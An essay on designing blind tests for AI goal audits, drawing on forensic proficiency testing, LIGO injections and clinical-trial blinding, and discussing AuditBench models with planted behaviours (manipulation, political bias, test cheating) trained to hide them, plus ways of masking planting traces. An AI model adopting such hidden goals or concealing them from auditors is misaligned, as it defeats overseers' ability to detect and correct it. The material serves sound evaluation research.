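Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, in which an examiner analyses a sample whose correct answer is already known. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. In a declared test, the sample is labelled as a test. In a blind test, it arrives among the examiner's real cases, and the custodian hides both the correct answer and the fact that it is a test until she has finished.

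### Why it matters whether the examiner knows

Most forensic laboratories rely on declared tests. According to Mejia and colleagues, 98% of laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test in 2014, but only 10% ran blind ones, down from more than 20% in 2002.

Declared tests probably overstate how well people perform in routine work. Commercial fingerprint tests use clearer prints than examiners meet in casework, and examiners who know about a test spend longer on it. In two studies of drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s, one covering 24 laboratories and the other 10, analysts missed more drugs when they didn't know about the test. False alarms also rose in the larger study but fell in the smaller one. In 2001, Parsons and colleagues found higher error rates in blind tests than in declared ones at two large state laboratories that measure lead in blood.

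Blind tests can also expose misconduct. An examiner who invents results can do honest work on a declared test, but she can't tell a blind test from her ordinary cases.

### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government corporation that works mainly for the city's police, began planting mock cases in September 2015. It started with blood samples, and by the end of 2017 it was also testing its drug, firearms, fingerprint, DNA and multimedia sections. The firearms verifications described earlier belong to the same programme, but those examiners knew they were doing a verification.

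The laboratory's Quality Division acts as custodian. It is separate from the sections that analyse evidence and reports directly to senior management. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how the division's staff build a test case. They invent a suspect using a fake-name website, pick a Houston address from an online map and take an incident number from the police records system. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the vendor's label. For a drugs case, they use police evidence that is due for destruction. For a fingerprint case, staff members handle an object such as a drinks can or a crowbar, and the local fingerprint database lists their prints under aliases.

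The mock evidence then follows the same route as real evidence. Staff take it to the police property room for a barcode and request the analysis in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. They then tell the officer about the case so that the officer will recognise it if an analyst calls with a question. Only the Quality Division can see in the laboratory's software which cases are tests. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a laboratory needs case managers to run such a programme. Sequential unmasking also relies on them.

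By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 of the 973 cases the division had submitted. Forty of the completed cases were verifications that the examiners knew about, leaving 861 blind cases. Analysts recognised 51 of these, or about 6%. The rate varied between sections: 31 of 284 drug cases, 13 of 381 toxicology cases and one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. These figures include only the suspicions that analysts reported. The laboratory encourages reports by giving a coffee-shop gift card for each correct one, but charges a dollar for each wrong one.

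The clues that gave away a test were often trivial. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the Quality Division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

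The laboratory counted all 901 results as satisfactory. The results that surprised the Quality Division came from its own mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, staff had contaminated a sample meant to contain only cocaine, and the analyst correctly found methamphetamine in it. Custodians therefore need to check their answer key. The tests also exposed mistakes outside the analysis. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on a drug package, so the laboratory added a third check.

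The programme has continued since then. A chart in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) shows blind cases submitted as late as December 2025.

### When "inconclusive" counts as a pass

The perfect score depends partly on what the laboratory counts as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners reached 570 conclusions. The researchers left out 12 for which nobody could establish the right answer, sometimes because an invisible pen mark identifying the gun had rubbed off. The other 558 divide as follows.

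| True answer | Examiners reported it | Examiners said "inconclusive" | Examiners reported the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 |
| Item unfit for comparison | 29 | 0 | Not applicable |

Examiners never matched bullets from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they gave no definite answer in 225 of the 558 decisions (40.3%), or 42.5% if we leave out the 29 items unfit for comparison. When the guns were different, examiners said so only about a quarter of the time.

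Neuman and colleagues accept an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound. A damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to support a decision, and an examiner who had to choose anyway would make mistakes. The laboratory deliberately picks difficult material, such as bullets from Glocks, which mark bullets poorly, so the rate of inconclusive answers in its tests doesn't show how often examiners are undecided in real cases.

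This is a reasonable defence of the individual answers, but it leaves the overall score hard to interpret. An examiner who said "inconclusive" every time would never make a false match or a false exclusion. To separate caution from evasion, someone would have to record before the test which items a competent examiner should be able to decide. Neuman and colleagues admit that the laboratory didn't do this consistently. The firearms section's managers also made the test evidence, set the expected answers and reviewed the results, so the scorers had an interest in a good score.

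The fingerprint results show a similar gap between avoiding false matches and finding true ones. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 prints from 144 mock cases. Examiners made no false identifications, but when the database contained the person who had left the print, only 41.7% of searches listed that person as a candidate. The search software may account for many of these misses, but either way the search doesn't lead a detective to the person who left the print.

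An auditor of a learned goal should be able to answer "inconclusive" too, since a forced answer would hide her uncertainty. The scorer then has to report separately how often she named the right goal, named a wrong one, or left the case undecided. If she named no wrong goals but left 90% of cases undecided, her method is seldom useful, though the answers it does give can be trusted.

### Why so few laboratories do it

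Realism is the first obstacle on the list that Mejia and colleagues drew from a meeting of laboratory managers. The evidence and paperwork in a planted case have to look real, down to the spelling mistakes. Examiners may notice details that don't fit, because they know which officers make large drug seizures and which drugs come from which neighbourhoods. The condition of real evidence is also hard to fake. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Houston laboratory's director, Peter Stout, who says that real evidence tends to be "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual".

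Then somebody outside the laboratory has to submit the case and keep it secret. This is manageable in Houston, where one police force sends most of the work, but harder in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the laboratory serves more than 100 agencies. The software has to track the case without revealing that it is a test, and staff have to keep the results from being released as real ones. Minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) record that even the Houston laboratory disclosed accidentally uploading two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database.

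Managers also worry about what the tests will find. Some forensic examiners have traditionally claimed an error rate of zero, and courts may force a laboratory to hand over its test results. Mejia and colleagues concluded that a programme needs a senior advocate within the organisation. Examiners may be less of an obstacle. In *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 examiners, few held strong views, and those whose laboratories ran blind tests viewed the tests more favourably than the others did.

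Stout estimated that Houston spends about as much on materials for blind tests as on declared tests. Published figures for 2018 are similar, with roughly $30,000 spent on blind supplies, almost all of it on blood samples, and $28,000 on commercial tests. Staff time is extra, and the laboratory's experience suggests that a programme needs at least two full-time people.

### Secret signals in physics

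Physicists have planted false evidence on a larger scale. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distances between mirrors. Before LIGO had detected any real waves, a few people were allowed to secretly move the mirrors the way a wave would. Everyone else knew that such a "blind injection" was possible, but not whether or when it would happen.

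In September 2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo recorded a strong signal. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Analysts spent months checking it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011, the collaboration opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was an injection, a fake signal planted as a test.

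Because the fake signal entered through the mirrors, it tested the instruments, the software and the collaboration's willingness to claim a discovery. Adding numbers to a data file would have tested only the later stages. But the exercise took up months of many people's time, and the possibility of an injection casts doubt on real signals. When LIGO recorded its first real wave in September 2015, the scientists had to make sure nobody had planted it.

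Searches for dark matter use a related method called salting. The LUX experiment looked for rare collisions between dark matter particles and xenon atoms in a tank of liquid xenon. During its final run, the team mixed fake collisions into the data and removed them only after the analysts had settled their rules for selecting events. Until then, an analyst tempted to discard an awkward event or rescue a promising one couldn't know whether it was real.

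Salting would be the easiest of these practices to use in an interpretability audit, because it doesn't require training a model. If an auditor has to interpret 200 features from a sparse autoencoder, the custodian could add ten false ones, made by randomly reassigning the activations of real features to other passages. If she finds convincing meanings in several of the false features, her interpretations of the real ones deserve less trust. This tests only how well she interprets features. To test whether she can find a goal, she needs a model whose goal is already known to someone else.

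### AuditBench

Models with planted goals can serve as mock cases. Organisers of earlier trojan-finding competitions planted answers by hiding triggers in networks for contestants to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest recent collection, with 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours.

Some of these are learned goals in the sense used here. One model tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

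Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the planted behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop confessing. The milder method used only good examples of evasion, while the harsher one also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with the two planting methods and the two concealment methods produced 56 models.

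The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A second AI model scored the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration.

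| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
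| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs. Tools that use its activations (white-box tools) had mixed results. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment, they made little difference. With the harsher concealment, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with them than with chat alone.

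White-box tools sometimes provided good clues. One model argued against AI regulation whenever someone raised specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. But it did so in 15 with each of two tools that need only the model's outputs. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger agent might make better use of the same clues, so the results don't show that white-box tools provide little information.

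The success criterion is also lenient. An auditor who had read the published list of behaviours could submit the same ten for every model and be right for 10 of the 14 behaviours, or 71% of the models, without examining any of the models. That success rate would be higher than any tool's in the study. Haiku 4.5 didn't have the list, but any agent trained on later text may have seen it.

### AuditBench is a declared test

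In forensic terms, AuditBench is a declared test, meaning that the custodian hides the answer but not the fact that it is a test. The agent knows from its instructions that the model has a planted behaviour and that its task is to identify it.

Knowing this gives the agent a reason to keep looking when the first conversations seem normal, whereas an auditor with an ordinary model might stop. The agent also never has to decide whether there is anything to find. The benchmark includes no models without a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would report one where there is none.

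A declared test is good enough for comparing tools if knowing it's a test helps all of them about equally. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench mainly for that purpose. But the 58% isn't a reliable guide to how often a real audit would miss a goal, because the drug-testing studies suggest that auditors would miss more when they didn't expect to find anything.

### A test the auditor doesn't know about

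To run the tests blind, a developer needs a steady flow of ordinary audits in which to hide them. Suppose it audits every new version of its models before release. A custodian outside the audit team would prepare models with planted goals and submit them as routine versions, each with a plausible name, a training summary and a request from a real product team that had agreed to take part. AuditBench's models wouldn't pass as routine versions, because their instructions identify them as "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and both the product and the company are fictitious.

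The auditor would receive her usual instructions and file her usual report, with "nothing found" and "inconclusive" among the allowed answers. The custodian would reveal the test only after she had filed the report. Auditors should know that the programme exists, as LIGO's scientists did, and should agree to it in general when they take the job.

Planting models carries three risks. A planted model could end up in a product, as the mock DNA profiles ended up in CODIS, so the release system must block it without the auditor being able to see the block. A fake alarm could reach senior managers and delay a real release. And an auditor who finds something disturbing might dismiss it as another test, which would be worse than having no tests. She should therefore treat every finding as real until the custodian tells her otherwise, which should happen only after she has filed her report.

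The number of ordinary audits is a bigger constraint. Houston aims for test cases equal to 5% of its casework. At that rate, 20 tests would require about 400 audits, which would take ten years for a developer that completes 40 a year. The developer could plant a goal in every second model instead, but the auditors would soon learn to expect one, and the test would hardly be blind. Blind testing therefore suits the many audits that AI agents can run better than the few that people do by hand.

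### Planted goals that look planted

Even if the paperwork is perfect, the auditor may be able to tell from the model itself that someone has tampered with it. This is the main difficulty in using blind tests in interpretability, because the auditor's tools can detect traces that ordinary users would never see.

Julian Minder and colleagues demonstrated one such trace in 2025. When developers train a model on a narrow subject, its activations shift even on unrelated text, and the shift can reveal the subject. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace measure how much the shift reveals. They run the planted model and the original on 10,000 passages from the web and average the difference between their activations at the first five tokens of each passage. They translate this average into words and ask an AI judge how many of the words relate to the planted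 behaviour. If many do, an auditor who has both models can guess the behaviour without understanding how the planted model works.

Training can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues tested 80 small models from an existing collection called Pando, in which each model follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning had degraded more, scoring 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original model's.

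The researchers then retrained all 80 models on pairs of better and worse answers, which recovered much of the lost quality. Retraining also improved the results of the logit lens, a tool that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one to see which words it would predict. The logit lens became better at recovering the hidden rule, especially in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Testing it only on the damaged models would therefore have underrated it.

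Damage doesn't always make an audit harder, though. Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased answers to medical questions and audited 163 of them. Models biased by race revealed more about the bias when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models biased by gender revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and they differ between biases, so a custodian can't correct an audit score for damage by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

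Attempts to hide one trace can leave another. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to reduce the shift in activations. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical models, the models picked up the style of the added conversations. With one set of conversations, 11.1% of their reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. An auditor could notice this, just as the Houston analyst noticed the neat handwriting. The added conversations were also unnecessary here, since these models showed almost no shift in activations without them.

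A better remedy was to blend the planted model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

At q = 1 the model has the planted behaviour at full strength, and at q = 0 it is the original model. In one model biased by patients' age, Wang and colleagues could lower q to 0.8 without weakening the bias, but at 0.6 and below the bias fell under their threshold. Between 0.6 and 0.8, a custodian can accept weaker behaviour in exchange for a more natural model.

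When Houston's tests looked unrealistic, the staff could study real police submissions and copy them. Custodians of planted models cannot do the same, because nobody has a comparable stock of large language models that developed hidden goals by themselves and whose goals have been reliably identified. Wang and colleagues instead compare their models with the original model, which is sensible but assumes that a model with a naturally learned goal would resemble one without it. They also warn that people could optimise for these measurements without making the models more realistic.

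The custodian can avoid this by letting ordinary training produce the goal, as Langosco and colleagues did with their CoinRun agent. She rigs the environment and leaves the rest of the training alone. Like moving LIGO's mirrors, this sends the fake signal through the whole system. But the answer key is less certain, and like Langosco and colleagues, she would need further experiments to identify the goal before she could mark anyone's answer. Directly planted goals give a clearer answer key in a less realistic model. A good test set would probably include both kinds and report their scores separately.

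### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor takes 20 blind tests and gets every one right. Her true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. We can ask how large p could be before such a run became too unlikely to believe, taking 5% as the limit:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

With 95% confidence, then, her error rate is below about 14%. If she gets one of the 20 wrong, that limit rises to about 22%. She needs 59 tests without an error to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

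The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real audits. Houston's firearms results show how much such assumptions affect the limit. Examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons between different guns, which would put the limit at 2.1%. If we count only the 37 comparisons in which they gave a definite answer, the limit rises to 7.8%. Both limits are too low, because the comparisons came from only 51 cases and one odd bullet could affect several comparisons.

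AuditBench has the same problem on a larger scale. It runs 896 audits per configuration, but they cover only 14 behaviours in a single base model. Sixteen audits of one model show how consistent the agent is with that model, but add little to what we know about how likely it is to succeed on a behaviour outside those 14.

Nobody is close to a perfect score on these audits, so the number of tests needed to compare two methods matters more in practice. With 20 tests, a success rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the difference between the best tool and chat alone. A developer would need about 75 independent audits with each method to detect a difference of that size reliably.

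All these figures concern missed or misidentified goals. Tests with planted goals can't measure how often an auditor reports a goal that isn't there.

### Paying for a useful test set

A set of 60 models, each with a different goal, would be just large enough to bring the limit below 5% if an auditor made no mistakes. AuditBench's published numbers give a rough estimate of what the set would cost. The table assumes that every conversation or document has 1,000 tokens and that a million generated tokens cost $10, though real prices vary widely.

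| Item | Quantity | Tokens generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: 3,000 demonstrations for each model, and 3,000 general ones that all models share | 183,000 | 183 million | $1,830 |
| Or documents: 40,000 for each model | 2.4 million | 2.4 billion | $24,000 |
| One AI audit of each model | 60 | 1.5 million | $15 |
| Sixteen AI audits of each model in each of 13 configurations | 12,480 | 312 million | $3,120 |

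The table leaves out some large costs. The agent has to reread its growing record of the audit at every step, which could make auditing several times more expensive. Computing time for training and running 60 large models is another expense. Concealment training requires more data, and making the models realistic takes repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues trained many versions of each biased model and kept only those that had learned the bias properly. Even so, a large AI developer could easily afford the computing.

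If the programme needs two full-time staff, as Houston's experience suggests, their salaries alone would probably exceed all the costs in the table. If a human audit takes one person a week, 59 tests would occupy that person for more than a year, with no time for real audits.

Human auditors can also take each test only once, because they remember the answer. An AI agent can start each test with no memory of earlier ones, so a developer can reuse the models as long as it keeps them and their answers private. Sheshadri and colleagues published the AuditBench models so that other researchers could use them, which makes them less useful as a secret test of future agents.

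## Hiding which model is which: allocation concealment and masked scoring

An auditor who expects to find a goal may find one in a model that has none. To measure such false alarms, a custodian must mix in control models that lack the goal, without letting the auditor know which models are controls.

Clinical trials face the same problem. Anyone who knows which patients get the treatment may select, treat or assess them differently. Trials take two precautions against this, and researchers have spent thirty years measuring how much difference they make.

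### Hiding the next assignment, then the treatment

In a randomised trial, chance determines whether each patient gets the new treatment or the comparison, which may be a placebo. Someone prepares a random list of assignments in advance, and each patient who joins gets the next one on the list.

Allocation concealment hides the next assignment from whoever enrols patients. The doctor has to decide whether a patient is suitable, and the patient has to consent, before either can learn which treatment comes next. Blinding hides the treatment after assignment from the patients, the staff who care for them or the people who measure the results. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting trials, concealment is always possible, but blinding sometimes isn't. For example, a surgeon has to know which operation she is performing, but she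 can accept the patient before learning which one it will be.

Allocation concealment and blinding prevent different errors. If a doctor believes in a new heart drug and knows that the next patient will get the placebo, she may decide that a very ill man is unsuitable for the trial, or ask him to come back another day. The two groups then differ before treatment starts, and blinding can't correct that difference. With concealment but no blinding, the groups start out alike, but staff may give one group extra care, and an assessor may read an ambiguous scan generously. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for planning trials, adds that people who know the treatment may withdraw patients or exclude them from the analysis for different reasons in each group.

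### How doctors get round concealment

The most common method has been the sealed envelope, which the doctor opens once the patient has consented. *Randomisation methods* explains that a doctor can easily defeat this by opening several envelopes before a clinic and matching patients to the treatments she wants them to have, or by holding an envelope against a bright light. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* lists other tricks, such as enrolling two patients together and swapping their envelopes, or judging an envelope's contents by weight. If the drug comes in numbered containers, a slight difference in appearance can give it away.

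Kenneth Schulz, an epidemiologist, collected anonymous accounts of such behaviour from doctors who attended his workshops. *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (Schulz, 1995) describes people holding envelopes up to the light and, at the other extreme, searching the chief investigator's office files for the code. Schulz remarked that trials "appear to annoy human nature" and concluded that this behaviour was not rare.

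If the list is predictable, a doctor may be able to work out the next assignment without cheating. Many lists use blocks to keep the groups equal in size. Suppose each block of four contains two drug and two placebo assignments in random order. In a trial without blinding, a doctor who sees two placebos at the start of a block knows that the next two patients will get the drug. Averaged over the six possible orders, she can know one assignment in three in advance. *Allocation concealment and blinding* warns about blocks of fixed size for this reason.

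Central randomisation removes most of these opportunities. The doctor phones or logs in to an office that holds the list, permanently registers the patient, and only then learns the assignment. This still depends on the office following its rules, and some offices have given out several assignments at once or told a doctor the next one before she had registered the patient.

### Measuring the damage

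To estimate how much these precautions matter, researchers collect many meta-analyses, each combining trials of similar treatments. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the results of trials that took a precaution with the results of those that didn't, then average the differences across the meta-analyses.

They usually report a ratio of odds ratios, or ROR. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 means the treatment helps. Then:

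ROR = odds ratio in trials without the precaution ÷ odds ratio in trials with it

An ROR of 0.64 is a 36% exaggeration. If 50 of every 100 untreated patients do badly, an odds ratio of 0.80 in a blinded trial means that about 44 of every 100 treated patients do badly. An unblinded trial with this bias would report an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.64 ≈ 0.51, or about 34 in 100. The apparent benefit would rise from 6 patients in 100 to 16.

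Estimates of the bias from inadequate or unclear allocation concealment have shrunk over time. In *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995), Schulz and colleagues found that trials with this problem exaggerated benefits by 30% to 40%. Wood and colleagues later analysed 804 trials in 102 meta-analyses and put the figure at 17%, as cited in *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dental trials. The most recent estimate, 8%, comes from *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), which combined the results of many such studies.

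Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Allocation concealment in randomised trials*, report that results from the worst-concealed trials also scattered widely above and below those of better trials. A biased trial therefore doesn't always err in the direction its investigators want, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

BRANDO (2012), one of the largest early analyses of blinding, pooled data from seven earlier studies of this kind. Trials that weren't double-blind exaggerated benefits by 23% when the outcome was subjective, such as a rating of pain or mood. BRANDO concluded that this lack of blinding mattered more than poor concealment.

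Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues used a more direct method in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). They collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Because both assessments come from the same trial, the patients and the treatment can't explain the difference between them. Unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average.

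In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. They separated the effects of blinding patients, healthcare providers and assessors, and emailed trial investigators when a publication was unclear about who had been blinded. Surprisingly, they found no average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with and without blinding in any of their five main comparisons.

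| People blinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 18 (132) | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Reports by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Healthcare providers | Their own decisions, such as readmitting a patient | 29 (173) | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Healthcare providers | Assessments by blinded patients or observers | 13 (91) | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
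| Assessors | Subjective judgements | 46 (397) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

Bias did not appear larger for more subjective outcomes either. The ROR for assessors was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected pattern, though the intervals overlap widely.

### Why the studies disagree

MetaBLIND's intervals don't rule out a bias large enough to matter. The interval for assessors runs from a 14% exaggeration to an 18% understatement. The estimate for patients' own reports is weak evidence, because it changed from 0.91 to 1.10 when Moustgaard and colleagues left out trials whose blinding was unclear.

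Comparing different trials is also risky, because trials with and without blinding differ in other ways. An unblinded trial may accept a wider range of patients and supervise them less closely, which can make a treatment look weaker. This would offset any exaggeration by unblinded assessors and leave an average near 1. Confounding can also make blinding seem more important than it is. In MetaBLIND's data, the odds of adequate concealment were three times as high in trials with blinded assessors, so a study of either precaution partly measures the effect of the other.

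In Wood's figures, poor concealment exaggerated subjective outcomes by 31% but objective ones by only 9%. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that, in theory, the type of outcome shouldn't matter, since a doctor who keeps very ill patients out of one group distorts both the death rate and the pain scores. The likely explanation is again that many poorly concealed trials were also unblinded.

Selection affects both kinds of study. A topic can enter MetaBLIND only if some of its trials were blinded and some weren't, which excludes fields where everyone considers blinding essential. Trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors avoid confounding, but investigators may have set them up where they already suspected bias. Such trials are also rare, and Moustgaard and colleagues found only three reviews of them, covering 51 trials.

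Newer reviews again favour blinding, at least for assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies. Comparisons within trials gave an ROR of 0.86 for unblinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), and comparisons between trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). One of the reviews behind the 0.86 figure covered cancer trials, where local investigators reported higher response rates than blinded central reviewers. But Pitre and colleagues rated nearly all 47 studies as probably or definitely at high risk of bias. When they restricted the comparison between trials to adjusted estimates, only one study remained, with an ROR of 1.04. That study appears to be MetaBLIND, which also covered 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials.

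Wang, Parpia and colleagues report larger effects, with an ROR of 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes and 0.36 for unblinded patients who report their own symptoms. The second figure probably rests on 12 trials in complementary and alternative medicine that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded parts. Hróbjartsson's group had earlier found an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations in those trials, and the usual conversion to odds ratios, e^(−0.56 × π/√3), gives 0.36. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the bias is as large in other trials, such as those of heart drugs.

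Blinding may also affect reports of harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found an ROR of 0.68 in trials that didn't blind participants, which suggests unblinded trials make drugs look safer. MetaBLIND's main analyses covered only benefits, but its secondary analysis of harms found a similar ROR of 0.64 for trials that weren't double-blind, though the interval just included 1.

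As recently as 2026, *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* described the evidence from comparisons between trials as mixed. This suggests that knowing the treatment distorts subjective judgements in some settings, but nobody can predict by how much in a new one. Goal audits are a new setting, and their outcomes are highly subjective.

The evidence for blinding also varies by role. It is strongest for outcome assessors, who do much the same job as a scorer in an audit. An auditor is closer to the statistician who analyses the data, and Pitre and colleagues found usable figures on blinded statisticians in only one study, which showed no effect but with great uncertainty. Trials therefore give a good reason to blind the scorer, but almost no evidence of what blinding the auditor would achieve.

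### Eight agents under code

A custodian could test an auditor's method on eight maze agents like the one that Mini and colleagues studied. She gives the networks different random starting weights, then randomly picks four to train with the cheese always near the top-right corner, so that they learn to seek the corner. The other four train with the cheese anywhere in the maze and serve as controls. Everything else about their training is the same.

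Some training runs will fail, so someone has to decide which agents to include, which is equivalent to enrolling patients in a trial. A custodian who knows which group each agent is in might discard a control because it wanders into the corner too often, which would make the test easier than it should be. She should instead set a rule in advance, such as reaching the cheese in 95% of training mazes, and have a script apply it to all the agents.

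The custodian then removes the original file names and dates, gives each agent a random code and keeps the key. The auditor examines all eight agents in the same way and submits a list of the four she believes seek the corner, with her reasons. She must not watch them run in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, since that would reveal the answer without her having to study their internals. The custodian releases the key only when the list is complete.

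An auditor who is merely guessing can pick four agents out of eight in 70 ways:

8! ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70

Only one of these is entirely correct. To get three of the four right, she must miss one of the four corner-seekers and choose one of the four controls in its place, which can happen in 4 × 4 = 16 ways.

| Corner-seekers correctly named | Ways | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
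| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

A perfect sort is good evidence for the method. Three out of four sounds respectable, but a guesser does at least that well 17 times in 70, or about 24% of the time. (The statistician R. A. Fisher used the same arithmetic in 1935 for a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first.)

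Even a useful method would often fail this standard. An auditor who judges each agent separately and is right nine times in ten will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Using more agents would help. With six of each kind, someone guessing at random names at least five of the six correctly in 37 of 924 cases, or 4%, so the auditor can swap one pair by mistake and still pass.

The custodian can also toss a coin for each agent instead of fixing the split at four and four, so that the auditor doesn't know how many corner-seekers there are. If her method is worthless, she has an even chance of being right about each agent whatever she answers, and she will get seven or more right only 3.5% of the time (9 of 256 cases). An auditor who is right nine times in ten will get seven or more right 81% of the time. The drawback is that the set may be lopsided, and once in 128 times all eight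 agents will be of the same kind.

Coin tosses also avoid predictable blocks. If the auditor knows that there are four agents of each kind and the custodian marks her answers one at a time, she can work out the last agent's kind without looking at it, and sometimes several more. With independent tosses, she can't infer the later agents' kinds from the earlier ones. The custodian should still release the whole key at once, because feedback on the first few agents would let the auditor adjust her method for the rest.

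### Controls that look the part

Drug containers that look different can reveal which patients in a trial are getting the drug. Differences between models can cause the same problem, because training that plants a goal often leaves other traces in the model. If the controls are untouched copies of the original language model, an auditor can sort the set perfectly by detecting which half was retrained, without learning anything about goals. The controls should therefore go through equally long training on something harmless, such as conversations that show a preference for short sentences.

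The maze agents have a subtler version of this problem. The controls have seen cheese all over the maze, so their cheese-tracking channels may work equally well everywhere, while the corner-seekers' channels may work best near the corner. An auditor who noticed this could sort all eight agents correctly without knowing what any of them was pursuing. The custodian could make this harder by training the controls with the cheese always near the bottom-left corner. Both groups would then have equally narrow training, and the auditor would have to find out which corner each agent seeks.

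Sorting alone can't establish that the auditor has found a goal, so the scorer also has to judge her written reasons.

Someone should also be able to act on what the auditor finds. According to SPIRIT, trials generally don't blind the committee that watches for harm to patients. Likewise, if an audit involves models that could do damage, a safety officer outside the test should have access to the key showing which model is which.

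### Explanations found in random networks

A control can also be a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found activity related to the emotions in the photographs because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

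*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks whose weights are still random. Researchers obtained plausible explanations of such networks from saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input influence the output), probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal methods. These methods include the main tools an auditor would use to look for a learned goal.

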